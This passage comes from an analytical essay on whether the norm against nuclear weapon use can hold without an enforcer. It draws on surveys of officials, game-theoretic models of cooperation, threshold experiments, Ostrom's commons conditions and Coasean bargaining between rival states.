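Few of the people in these surveys will ever advise a president, so several researchers have studied officials instead. Reid Pauly, a political scientist, examined declassified records of 26 political-military games that the US government ran during the Cold War, in which teams of officials and officers played the leaders of governments in an invented crisis. In 2018 he reported that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, whether or not the enemy had any. They feared escalation, doubted that the weapons would be militarily useful, and worried about precedent and reputation. The minutes of real meetings show a similar mixture of reasons.

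The games have an advantage over the minutes because Pauly could see the same kind of people face many crises, including some worse than any that have happened. But the games are an imperfect guide to behavior in a real crisis. The absence of real deaths should make players bolder, while the presence of senior colleagues should make them more careful, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

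More recent surveys also find officials more cautious than the public. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, compared ordinary Americans with military officers and strategists and found the professionals significantly more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. He attributes the gap to how much people know and think about nuclear weapons. Members of the public who knew or thought more about them answered more like the professionals. If knowledge causes the reluctance, a crisis that forced everyone to think about nuclear war might make the public more cautious than surveys suggest. But people may also learn about nuclear weapons because they already fear them. Peace Research Center Prague's *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes* reports large differences between elite and public views on such strikes in Britain, too.

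Schwartz defends the use of public surveys by citing Joshua Kertzer's review of 162 experimental effects measured in both elites and the public. In over 98% of them, the two groups moved in the same direction. This doesn't contradict Logan, because officials may start out much less willing to use nuclear weapons and still become more willing for the same reasons as everybody else. Public surveys are therefore a fairly good guide to what would change officials' minds, even though they are a poor guide to how many officials would support a strike.

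Public opinion can change officials' minds about using nuclear weapons. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Herzog, Sukin, Smetana and Marek Vranka, 2025) reports an experiment on British members of parliament and on American and British government employees in policy jobs. The researchers described three crises and varied the reported share of the public that supported a nuclear strike. The first crisis was an Iranian chemical attack, to which the West might respond by using nuclear weapons first, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?*. Officials who read that the public favoured a strike were significantly more likely to support one themselves and to think their country would carry it out.

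The experiment's result fits Bicchieri's account of social norms, in which people follow a norm partly because they believe others think they ought to. The military situation was the same for everyone, but the officials' own willingness changed with what they were told other people would accept. That information would not have swayed someone with a purely moral objection, but it would have swayed a politician who simply wanted to keep her seat. The result therefore can't show whether the officials had changed their minds about what was right or only about what was politically safe.

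In the second crisis, North Korea had already used a nuclear weapon and officials had to consider whether to retaliate. Public support swayed British government employees but had no significant effect on American ones or on members of parliament. Herzog and his colleagues suggest that other considerations matter more than public opinion once somebody has broken the taboo. Samples of officials tend to be small, so modest effects are easy to miss. Still, the explanation is plausible, because the nuclear taboo forbids first use much more clearly than retaliation. If it is right, public opinion would restrain leaders least in a war that had already become nuclear.

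In the third crisis, the participants were only observers of a confrontation between India and Pakistan. All the groups found India's nuclear threats more credible when the Indian public supported them. Sukin says in Oxford DPIR's *Lauren Sukin publishes new article exploring who really shapes nuclear decision-making* that domestic support could therefore strengthen deterrence but would also increase the danger if publics became more hawkish. A public that would never accept nuclear use supports the norm but makes its own government's threats less credible.

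## Can a norm against catastrophe enforce itself?

Many of the people in these surveys would give up the norm against nuclear use for a large enough gain. If leaders resemble them, the norm can last only as long as keeping it serves each government's own interests. An agreement is self-enforcing when each party does best to keep it as long as the others do. In 1651 Thomas Hobbes argued that people could not keep the peace this way. *Introduction to 'The Possibility of Cooperation'*, by the political theorist Michael Taylor, explains his argument that everyone would prefer the security of mutual restraint, but without a state nobody has an incentive to hold back. Game theorists have since found some conditions under which agreements can be self-enforcing without a state.

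### Cooperation between selfish players

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of Hobbes's problem. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat, without knowing what the other will do. In the traditional terms, which Helbing and Johansson use, each player gets the reward (R = 3) if both cooperate and the punishment (P = 1) if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets the temptation (T = 5) and the other gets the sucker's payoff (S = 0). Each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so two selfish players both cheat and get 1 each, though they could have had 3. The economist Scott Barrett (1999) writes that when they play only once, decentralisation is "fatal to the collective good".

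Cooperation becomes possible if the players expect to meet again. Let the discount factor, δ, be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. Suppose each player cooperates until the other cheats, and then cheats forever. A player who always cooperates gets

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

A player who cheats now gets T once and P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that cooperating is at least as good when R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

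δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. Players who value the next round at least half as much as this one can therefore sustain cooperation out of self-interest alone, without an enforcer.

This assumes that the other player always notices cheating. If a breach is noticed only with probability ψ, *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) shows that the threshold becomes (T − R) divided by (T − R) + ψ(R − P). If half of all breaches go unnoticed, it rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Nobody would overlook a nuclear explosion in a war, but breaches involving other dangers are easier to miss. The paper is mainly about work and the race to develop advanced AI. On most of the eight dimensions he compares, Dasdan rates that race as harder to restrain than the weapons that states have managed to control.

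The threat to punish forever is also hard to believe. Once somebody has cheated, both players would do better to resume cooperating and get 3 each. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argues that enforcement of such agreements therefore tends to be weak even when countries deal with each other repeatedly. A shorter punishment is easier to believe but deters less. Cheating brings an immediate gain of 2, and each round of punishment lowers the cheater's payoff by 2. If the punishment lasts two rounds, players will cooperate only if δ is at least 0.62. If it lasts one round, δ must be 1, which means players must care about the future as much as the present.

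### Why nuclear war strains the result

Nuclear weapons make cooperation easier if the victim can be relied on to carry out the punishment. With P at −1,000 instead of 1, the threshold then falls from 0.5 to 0.002, and even an extremely impatient government will refrain. In the prisoner's dilemma the victim will certainly punish, because a player who expects the other to cheat gets 1 by cheating too and 0 by cooperating.

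Two nuclear-armed states are often in a different game, usually called chicken, though Helbing and Johansson call it snowdrift. In chicken, mutual cheating is the worst outcome, worse than being the only one to cooperate. Suppose a limited nuclear strike does 100 units of damage to the victim, and retaliating would start an all-out war that does 1,000. Once the strike has landed, a selfish victim does better not to retaliate. An attacker who expects this has no retaliation to fear, so the argument for cooperation fails.

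The size of the punishment partly makes up for doubt about whether the victim will retaliate. Dasdan's formula also works if ψ is the chance that the victim retaliates rather than the chance that it notices. With P at −1,000 and a 1% chance of retaliation, the threshold is only 0.17. This is essentially Waltz's argument that the possibility of retaliation is enough to deter an attack.

His argument fails if the attack destroys the victim's ability to strike back. It also fails for the 155 states that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector. Only a third party could punish an attack on one of these states.

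A government may also lose power before the next round. The discount factor reflects both a player's patience and the chance that the player will be in the next round. Suppose a leader values a future payoff at 95% of a present one but thinks he has only a 40% chance of staying in power long enough to receive it. His effective discount factor is 0.38 (0.95 × 0.40), which is too low for cooperation at the original payoffs.

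Losing a war has a similar effect because it makes restraint worth less. If a losing government expects only 1.5 from each further round of restraint, while T and P stay at 5 and 1, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.875. A leader with a discount factor of 0.8 would keep the norm in peacetime but break it while losing a war, despite being just as patient. No nuclear-armed government has yet been in quite this position.

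False alarms are another problem, and Dasdan's result covers only undetected breaches. If two players punish any breach forever, the first false alarm permanently ends their cooperation. If Stanislav Petrov's superiors had applied such a rule to the false warning of five missiles, they would have started a nuclear war.

### Who punishes when nobody has to?

Third parties have a reason to leave punishment to others. Cutting off trade with a nuclear attacker costs money and may be dangerous, while everyone benefits if the attacker suffers. In "An Evolutionary Approach to Norms" (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this problem on a computer with 20 players. A player who cheated gained 3 points, and each of the others lost 1. Anyone who saw the cheating could punish it, in which case the cheat lost 9 points and the punisher lost 2. Players copied whichever strategies did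 best. Because punishers lost points, players often stopped punishing, and cheating spread.

Axelrod then let players punish those who saw cheating and did nothing, which he called a metanorm. A player who ignored a cheat could now lose 9 points too. If one other player is watching, punishing the cheat loses fewer points on average than ignoring him whenever the chance of being punished for ignoring him is above 2/9, or about 22%. The norm against cheating took hold in all five of Axelrod's runs with the metanorm. American secondary sanctions work in roughly this way, since they penalise foreign banks that do business with a country under sanctions.

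Self-enforcement may not last. According to *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems*, norms in Axelrod's model can collapse when the simulation runs for much longer, and this can be a reason to create a central authority. When nobody cheats, players who would never punish cheating do just as well as those who always would, so the willingness to punish can fade unnoticed. Governments can foresee this problem, unlike simulated players, but none has had to punish a nuclear attack in 81 years, so they lack practice.

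Metanorms also work badly when some players are much more powerful than others. In simulations with two groups of unequal power, punishing those who failed to punish violators did not sustain the norm without a more elaborate system of sanctions. The United States can penalise a European bank for trading with Iran, but few governments could do the same to the United States if it traded with an ally that had used nuclear weapons.

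Even willing punishers need to agree on what to punish. Hadfield and Weingast (2012) model this problem in *What is Law?*. A seller deals separately with two buyers, A and B, and can sometimes save money by delivering something worse than promised. He will behave if both would boycott him for one round, but not if only one would. However, each buyer has her own idea of what counts as cheating, which depends on her business and which nobody else can predict. It would not help for A to promise to punish whatever B regards as cheating, because the seller would not know what to avoid.

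Hadfield and Weingast's solution is an institution that publicly classifies acts as wrongful or not but cannot punish anyone. Village elders and the merchant courts of medieval Europe played this role. In the model, two buyers, A and B, both boycott a seller whenever the institution declares that he has wronged either of them. A does not care about B, but she joins the boycott even when only B was wronged, because if she stayed out, B and the seller would conclude that she no longer thought the system was worth supporting. Nobody would then expect a joint boycott again, and A would lose her own protection.

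How far A must agree with the institution before she joins a boycott depends on how often the seller would cheat her. Suppose she values the goods at 10, pays 6, has a discount factor of 0.9, and would be cheated a fifth of the time if nothing deterred the seller. Boycotting for one round costs her an expected profit of 2. If the institution condemns a share r of the acts she regards as cheating, the boycott saves her 2r in every later round, which is worth 18r today. Joining is therefore worthwhile if r is at least one-ninth. If the seller would cheat her only 5% of the time, boycotting costs her more and prevents smaller losses, so r must be at least 78%. These figures assume that B is certain to join in.

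So consensus can matter among people who care only about themselves, even if they don't privately think the act is wrong. They need a public standard for which acts will be punished, and that standard has to match their own interests often enough. The line between nuclear and conventional weapons works unusually well because no court has to decide whether an explosion was nuclear.

Whether a nuclear attack was wrongful is less clear. In its 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the laws of war, but it could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them in extreme self-defence, with its survival at stake. A government would be most likely to use them in that situation, which is also when other governments would most need to agree on whether the use was lawful.

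Hadfield and Weingast prove only that an order enforced by boycotts is possible, not that one will emerge. The buyers' incentive to join a boycott also depends on there being only two of them, since each knows that the boycotts would end if she refused. Most of the world's 197 states are too small for their refusal to sanction a nuclear attacker to make much difference, so this incentive gives them little reason to take part. It is strongest for the few economies large enough to make sanctions fail by staying out, such as the United States, China and the European Union. The United States and China are nuclear-armed, and either may be the attacker or its ally.

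### When the catastrophe is the punishment

Barrett's 2013 paper on climate change describes how an agreement can hold without anyone punishing defectors. Suppose that disaster strikes if countries' combined efforts fall short of a known threshold. If the others do their share and the total only just reaches the threshold, a country that slacks off brings the disaster on itself as well as everyone else. If the disaster is bad enough, no country then wants to slack off and, in Barrett's words, "nature herself enforces" the agreement. But if nobody else makes an effort, no country can prevent the disaster alone, so none has a reason to try. The threshold therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, much like the stag hunt.

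Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested this idea in 2008, before Barrett had worked out the theory. They put students in groups of six and gave each €40. In each of ten rounds, every player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate fund. If the group's contributions reached €120, the players kept what they had left. If not, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it, depending on the version of the game. Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%.

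The failures at the lower risks are hardly surprising. A player who paid €2 in every round kept €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody paid anything, a player could expect to keep €4 at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. So on average, contributing brought no gain at 50% and a loss at 10%. Only the 90% version tested whether groups would avert a disaster that was clearly worth averting, and half of them failed.

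Barrett blames those failures on the experiment's rule against communication. In his analysis, a treaty would have solved the problem. If all six players signed, each would pay €20 and keep €20. If one stayed out, the other five would together pay only €84, or €16.80 each, leaving the outsider to supply the missing €36. He would keep €4 if he paid, and €4 on average if he took the 90% risk of losing his €40, so nobody would want to leave. But this works only if the five can commit to paying €84 and no more. Barrett justifies that assumption by the custom that states keep their treaties, which is outside his model. The threat of catastrophe therefore holds the agreement together only if that norm already exists.

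Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, ran an experiment in which players could make proposals and non-binding pledges before they acted. They divided 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1. Each chip bought paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group bought too few, each member lost about €15 from an initial €31. Ten groups played each of four versions of the game.

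| What the players knew | Average chips bought per group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 chips needed, loss of €15 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 chips needed, loss between €10 and €20 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 chips needed, loss of €15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 needed, loss between €10 and €20 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation collapsed when students didn't know the threshold, but not when they didn't know how large the loss would be. When the group needed exactly 150 chips, a student who bought none while the others bought 15 each would save €6 but lose €15, plus €0.75 in small benefits. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range reduced the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. The students again faced a prisoner's dilemma, because a chip that cost €1 was worth €2 to the group but only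 €0.20 to its buyer (€0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 in small benefits).

When players knew the threshold, 98% of them contributed at least as much as they had pledged. When they didn't, groups proposed higher targets, averaging about 166 chips, but most players broke their pledges. Barrett and Dannenberg compare this to climate negotiations, in which governments announce an ambitious goal, promise less than it requires and do less than they promised.

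Other researchers have found much the same pattern. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and that players did worst when they did not even know the probabilities of its possible values. Groups did better when members signalled early that they were willing to contribute. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) found support for the prediction that a small amount of uncertainty is harmless and that cooperation fails only beyond a dividing line. With the 2012 payoffs, that line would be at a range of about 16 chips, far narrower than the 100 the students faced. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that even a vague threshold is better than none, because players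 who fear a disaster contribute more than players who face only gradual damage.

For nuclear weapons, the corresponding threshold is the amount of nuclear use that would start a general war. If leaders believe, as Kennedy did, that nobody could stop escalation after any use, the threshold is one explosion and everyone knows where it is. Refraining is then close to a coordination problem. If they believe that a few small, precise strikes might stay limited, the threshold is uncertain, and each may be tempted to see how far it can go. The experiments therefore suggest that governments need to agree on where the threshold is more than on how terrible crossing it would be. This fits Schelling's view that the nuclear line is valuable because it has no exceptions.

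But the laboratory result is probably too gloomy for general nuclear war, because the students stood to lose only €15. Had they stood to lose more than €95, each expensive chip that moved the group through the uncertain range would have been worth its price to the student who bought it. A government that would lose most of its cities has reason enough to stop if there is even a small chance of crossing the threshold, so it doesn't need to know exactly where the threshold is. The uncertainty matters more when leaders expect the worst result of a small strike to be bad but bearable. Students playing for small sums also can't show how leaders behave in a war, when refraining may mean accepting defeat.

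### Why one defector can matter

In the version with a known threshold and a known loss, two groups failed, each because one student contributed far less than promised, even though the other nine members were reliable.

Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* sorts global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it helps provide them, by whose effort they depend on. Some need only a single best effort. Others need mutual restraint, which Barrett describes in a chapter title as agreement on what states ought not to do. A table in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, an article from AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, gives asteroid defence as an example of the first kind and nuclear non-use as an example of the second.

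Adding countries helps when only one needs to act, but hurts when all must refrain. Suppose that nine countries could each deflect an asteroid and that each independently has a 50% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one acts is 99.8%. If nine nuclear-armed states each independently have a 99% chance of refraining in some dangerous period, the chance that all nine refrain is only 91%. A tenth nuclear-armed state would lower that chance further, however responsible the other nine are.

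Non-use is not quite as fragile as this suggests, because one breach would not necessarily end everyone else's restraint. If one state exploded a nuclear weapon over an empty test range in wartime, the other eight nuclear-armed states could still refrain, and might be keener to punish violations. But the explosion would end the record of non-use that Schelling valued, and weaken the expectation of compliance on which Bicchieri's social norms depend.

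Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that treaties can be designed so that a country loses by defecting alone. If members trade freely with each other but not with outsiders, and losing that trade costs a country more than it gains by free riding, every country wants to be a member as long as the others are. *International cooperation and competition in orbit-use management* (Jain and Rao, 2022) applies a similar idea to satellites, whose wreckage could set off a chain of collisions that makes some orbits unusable. In its model, each country lets satellite companies sell services to its citizens only if the companies meet its rules. This makes it costlier to quit a treaty on removing debris and leave the work to others.

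A comparable arrangement for nuclear use would have governments promise in advance to stop trading with any state that used a nuclear weapon first. The promises would be easiest to believe if each took effect only when enough other governments joined in, because then no government would lose trade alone. Governments would still want to make exceptions for their friends and for the countries that sell them oil, a problem that defeats so many sanctions.

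### Ostrom's conditions among nuclear-armed states

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom describes farmers, herders and fishers who had solved problems like these without a central enforcer, sharing a resource for generations. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 forbids villagers to send more cows to the common summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. A local official who catches an offender can fine him and keep half the fine, which gives the official a reason to check.

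Ostrom compared lasting arrangements with failed ones and found eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to meet. Nuclear-armed states meet some of them.

| Ostrom's condition | Among nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the group | Mostly met: there are nine members, though Israel does not acknowledge its weapons and others could join |
| Rules that suit the situation and share costs and benefits fairly | Doubtful: countries without the weapons carry much of the risk |
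| Those affected by the rules can help change them | Weak: the ban treaty's members and the nuclear-armed states reject each other's rules |
| Monitoring | Strong for explosions, weaker for preparations |
| Graduated sanctions, starting small | Almost absent |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Partial: some rivals have hotlines, but five states can veto any Security Council decision |
| Outside authorities respect the group's right to make rules | Met, because nobody stands above these states |
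| Smaller arrangements nested in larger ones | Shrinking: regional nuclear-free zones remain, but New START has expired |

Other researchers have tried to extend Ostrom's conditions beyond the village. Jain and Rao note that Brian Weeden and Tiffany Chow drew on them to propose nested layers of rules for satellites, and that in another 2012 paper Weeden and others expressed reservations about putting such a scheme into practice. Nuclear-armed states are a smaller group than satellite operators, and Dasdan's summary of Ostrom's conditions includes small size. But the people of Törbel were neighbours who all needed the same pasture, whereas Pakistan and India, or North Korea and the United States, share little beyond an interest in not being attacked.

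Monitoring is the condition for self-enforcement that nuclear non-use meets best. A worldwide network of seismic and other sensors, built to check compliance with a ban on nuclear tests, detected all six of North Korea's underground explosions, and a nuclear explosion in a war would be much more obvious. The main gap is a bomb delivered by truck or ship, because it could be clear that someone had broken the norm but not whom to punish.

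The lack of graduated sanctions is more serious. In Ostrom's cases, a first offence usually brought a small penalty, which reminded the offender of the rule and showed everyone else that somebody was watching. The arrangement survived honest mistakes and bad years, and the group got regular practice at punishing. With nuclear non-use, even the smallest breach is a nuclear explosion, and the best-prepared response is nuclear retaliation.

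Governments could practise enforcing the norm against nuclear use by penalising nuclear threats, which are the closest thing to a minor offence. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, declared both the use of nuclear weapons and the threat to use them inadmissible. They attached no penalty, and Russia continued to make threats.

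## Can restraint between rivals work like a market?

Markets, like boycotts and repeated dealings, can keep order without an enforcer. Thousands of firms supply a large city with food every day, though no official plans the deliveries and the firms don't share a goal. Some theorists think rival states can restrain one another in a similar way, by responding to each other's prices, offers and threats. If they are right, nuclear peace doesn't depend on agreement that nuclear use is wrong.

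### Order that nobody planned

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, explained how an economy can use knowledge that no single person has. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises. Firms that use tin then use less or switch to substitutes, and firms that can supply more do so. Hardly any of them know why tin has become scarce, and they don't need to. Hayek compared prices to "a system of telecommunications" that passes on only the most essential information. He thought a planning board couldn't do as well, because much of the relevant knowledge is local and soon out of date, such as which ship has an empty hold this week.

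The political scientist Kenneth Waltz applied similar reasoning to states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that just as firms pursuing profit create a market that none of them intended, states pursuing survival create a balance of power, because when one state grows too strong, others arm themselves or ally against it. Tong (2024), in *State of nature versus states as firms*, describes this analogy as an often overlooked part of Waltz's book. It accounts for differences in size better than the older comparison between states and Hobbes's individuals without a government. Hobbes thought people were roughly equal, since even the weakest could kill the strongest, but states, like firms, vary greatly in size.

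Hayek and Waltz together suggest a strong explanation of nuclear peace. A government can judge the consequences of an attack from the threat of retaliation, much as a buyer relies on a price without knowing the reasons behind it. Soviet leaders needed only a rough idea of the risk that an American president would defend West Berlin, whether out of principle, pride or fear of losing the next election. In 1961, when refugees were pouring out of East Germany through the city, the East Germans and their Soviet backers walled off West Berlin instead of seizing it. That stopped the refugees at a risk both governments were willing to take. The two sides in the Cold War disagreed about almost everything, including who had the right to be in Berlin, yet each adjusted to the other.

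A world government trying to settle such disputes would have to find out how much each country cared about each piece of territory, and every country would have a reason to exaggerate. In a standoff, governments partly reveal how much they care by the risks they are willing to take.

### Bargaining over harm

Prices can guide people only where something is for sale. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase, a British economist, showed how people could bargain over harms that have no market price. In his main example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbour's farm and destroy crops. Two steers destroy $3 worth a year and three destroy $6 worth, so the third adds $3 of damage.

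If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the third steer costs him $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of the steer, so keeping it still costs the rancher the $3 he turns down. Either way, he keeps the third steer only if it earns him more than $3, so the law affects who pays but not how many cattle there are.

Other economists later named this result the Coase theorem, and Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, calls it one of the most influential and controversial ideas in postwar economics. It holds only if bargaining costs nothing, an assumption Coase himself thought "very unrealistic". People have to find the other party, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps it, and these costs often prevent a deal.

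Coase also treated harm as reciprocal. Stopping the cattle hurts the rancher, just as letting them roam hurts the farmer, so the question is which harm to avoid. The superpowers settled the Cuban missile crisis in a similar way. Soviet missiles in Cuba alarmed the United States, and American missiles in Turkey alarmed the Soviet Union. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles, and Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove the missiles from Turkey, which he did by the following April. Neither government conceded that it had been wrong to deploy its missiles.

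### Why rivals build institutions

If bargaining took no effort or money, governments could strike such deals as needed and would have no use for permanent rules. The political scientist Robert Keohane reversed this argument in *The Demand for International Regimes* (1982). He defined a regime as the principles, norms, rules and procedures that governments expect one another to follow on a subject such as trade. Coase's result requires clear legal liability, perfect information and bargaining that takes no effort or money, and world politics never meets any of these conditions. Keohane concluded that governments create regimes to partly make up for this, because regimes make agreements easier to reach.

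Suppose each separate agreement takes 5 units of effort to negotiate. A regime takes 12 units to set up, but each agreement reached within it takes only 2. Four agreements take 20 units with or without the regime, and from the fifth onwards the regime takes less. This is why Keohane expected governments to form regimes when they have many connected issues to settle, and to make one-off deals otherwise.

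Nuclear rivals have made it easier to communicate and to check each other's promises. During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in English, and in 1963 the two governments set up a direct line between their capitals. Keohane used an example from economics in which a used-car buyer can't tell a good car from a bad one and so may buy nothing, even when a sale would benefit both sides. Governments negotiating over missiles have the same difficulty, so under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty), American and Soviet inspectors watched the other side destroy its missiles, 2,692 in total.

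The best-developed market account of cooperation between states, Keohane's, depends on a norm. He thought regimes resembled contracts more than governments, because regimes have no power of their own to punish, governments often bend the rules, and any member can leave. But he assumed that governments already had "a prior context of power, expectations, values, and conventions", and didn't claim that self-interest alone could produce regimes. He also thought most regimes shared a norm of reciprocation, under which a government helps others now without knowing exactly what it will get back. Governments need this norm because favours have no prices. Without it, every deal would have to leave every important party better off at once, and nobody has time to arrange that in a sudden military threat.

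### Paying a rival

In the working paper *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*, Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay argue that Keohane overlooked another condition, that the parties can pay each other. Coase's farmer and rancher can, but governments often can't or won't. There are exceptions. For example, after the United States lost a World Trade Organization case brought by Brazil over American cotton subsidies, it kept the subsidies and agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year.

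In their model, one state makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and if the other refuses, each gets a fixed payoff, such as the result of a war. Suppose country A could withdraw up to four missile batteries from its border with country B. B gains 8 units from the first withdrawal, 6 from the second, 4 from the third and 2 from the fourth. A loses 1 unit from the first, 3 from the second, 5 from the third and 7 from the fourth. Withdrawing two batteries produces the largest combined gain, which is B's 14 units minus A's 4, or 10. If war would be worse for A than any deal in the table, A's offer depends on how well B would do by fighting.

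| | B would get 8 from fighting | B would get 18 from fighting |
|---|---|---|
| No payments possible | A withdraws one battery; combined gain 7 | A withdraws three; combined gain 9 |
| Payments possible | A withdraws two and B pays A 6; combined gain 10 | A withdraws two and pays B 4; combined gain 10 |

When A and B can pay each other, B's strength affects who pays but not how many batteries A withdraws. This is Coase's result with military power in place of the law. Governments can get some of the same benefit without cash by trading concessions on different issues.

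Payments do not always prevent war. If A doesn't know how well B would do by fighting, the ability to pay can make bargaining more likely to break down. Changes in power are a bigger problem. If B is about to become stronger, A may prefer to fight now, because nobody can hold B to a promise not to exploit its strength later. B can buy A off if the change is small, but Kennard and colleagues find that no peaceful deal exists above a certain size. A country close to building its first nuclear weapon may be in B's position, and Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 partly to prevent such a change. Bargaining is therefore likely to fail when a new nuclear power is about to appear.

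### Conventions and cheap bargaining

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Google DeepMind, develop the idea of order without shared values in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (2025), a paper about governing AI. They reject the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would agree on a single ethics. They think conventions, sanctions and institutions hold societies together while people go on disagreeing. Members of opposing parties in a legislature, for example, want different things but follow the same procedures. People may obey a rule they dislike because they accept the process that produced it, fear the state, benefit from the system as a whole or have got used to it.

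Leibo and colleagues therefore want many overlapping authorities, from individual users to regulators, to decide how AI systems should behave. They think the fundamental danger is that one person, company or AI system might gain overwhelming power. The balance of power that Waltz described also depends on nobody becoming too strong.

Their argument supports limited agreement more than no agreement. They say societies need a shared understanding of what behaviour is appropriate, and that living with disagreement often depends on widely held procedural norms and on condemning extreme acts such as war crimes. Using a nuclear weapon on a city would be an obvious candidate for such condemnation. This is close to consensus in the sense used here, where people agree that an act is ruled out without agreeing why. Many of their examples also involve a government. American schools desegregated partly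 because federal authorities forced them to, and no equivalent authority could force a nuclear-armed state to comply.

Séb Krier, a co-author of the paper, takes the market comparison further in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier proposes that everyone could have an AI agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them at almost no cost. Deals that are now too much trouble to negotiate would become routine. For example, the agent of a family with an asthmatic child could charge diesel lorries for using the street, and a lorry's agent would pay or take another route. Ten thousand residents' agents could instantly form a coalition and name a single price for accepting a factory's pollution.

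Krier hopes that such bargaining might one day help with "the complexities of interstate disputes". But he accepts that the state must enforce the agents' contracts, that the choice of who starts with which rights is political, and that threats to civilisation are not open to bargaining. He also accepts that rulers can break their promises, because no outside body enforces contracts with them. He thinks public records of what each side agreed would discourage rulers from doing so. They might, but governments have often broken published treaties.

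In comments on the essay at the Cosmos Institute, which published it, one reader worried that people with more powerful agents could cheat the payment system and bribe whoever enforced it. Another pointed out that some of the effort and expense of bargaining is useful because it shows that a person is serious. This matters between nuclear rivals, where calling up reservists is a convincing signal partly because it is expensive. If AI agents could exchange thousands of threats an hour for free, a government would have little reason to believe any of them. AI agents would be more useful for the slow parts of arms control, such as drafting definitions and finding trades across dozens of weapon types.

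### Rights, enforcement and exit

Coase thought people couldn't trade until the law had settled who started with which rights. Governments accept most of the world's borders, but they dispute several of the places where nuclear-armed states might fight, including Kashmir, Taiwan and eastern Ukraine. Each side thinks the territory already belongs to it or to its partner, so each sees a proposal to pay for it as a demand to buy its own property.

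Ukraine also shows what can happen to a trade that nobody enforces. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads remained on Ukrainian territory, though Moscow kept control of their launch codes. Ukraine sent them to Russia in return for fuel for its power stations and, in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, a promise from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, and Ukraine couldn't take the warheads back. The missile treaty of 1987 was a safer bargain, because both sides destroyed their missiles over the same three years and either could have stopped if the other cheated.

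Leaving also works differently between rivals than in a market. A customer who dislikes a shop can go elsewhere and has nothing more to fear from the shopkeeper. Keohane was right that governments can leave agreements. The United States left its treaty with Russia on missile defences in 2002, and the 1987 missile treaty ended in 2019. But leaving an agreement does not take a government out of range of its rival's missiles.

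Because only nine states have nuclear weapons, the closest economic comparison is a market with a few large firms, which may cooperate, fight a price war or alternate between the two. Keohane made this comparison himself. The more serious difference between nuclear rivalry and a market is in how people learn the consequences of their decisions. Manufacturers buy tin every day, so one who misjudges the price loses some money and corrects the mistake. In 1982 Argentina's rulers misjudged the consequences of seizing the Falklands, and they learned them by losing a war. Nobody has yet made a nuclear attack on a state that could respond in kind, so governments can only guess the consequences, and one bad guess could kill millions.

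Order in Waltz's sense is also compatible with war. A market can work well while individual firms go bankrupt, and European states balanced against one another for centuries while fighting frequent wars. His analogy explains why no single state has come to dominate the others, but he explained the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945 by how much damage they would do.

### Threats and offers

Refusing a threat can leave someone worse off than before, unlike refusing an offer. Suppose a government offers its rival 10 units for an island that the rival values at 15. The rival refuses and loses nothing. If the government instead threatens a strike that would do 1,000 units of damage to the rival, a rival that believes the threat will hand over the island and lose 15. The rival chooses the better of its two options in both cases, but in the second case the government created the worse option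 to get the island, and the rival would be better off if the government had never approached it.

Keohane called agreements between unequal states voluntary, but stressed that powerful states often limit what weaker ones can choose. He also rejected Hobbes's view that a promise made under a threat to one's freedom or life is binding. A market account can therefore describe a peace that rests on extortion, but it gives the victim no reason to keep the peace once the threat weakens.

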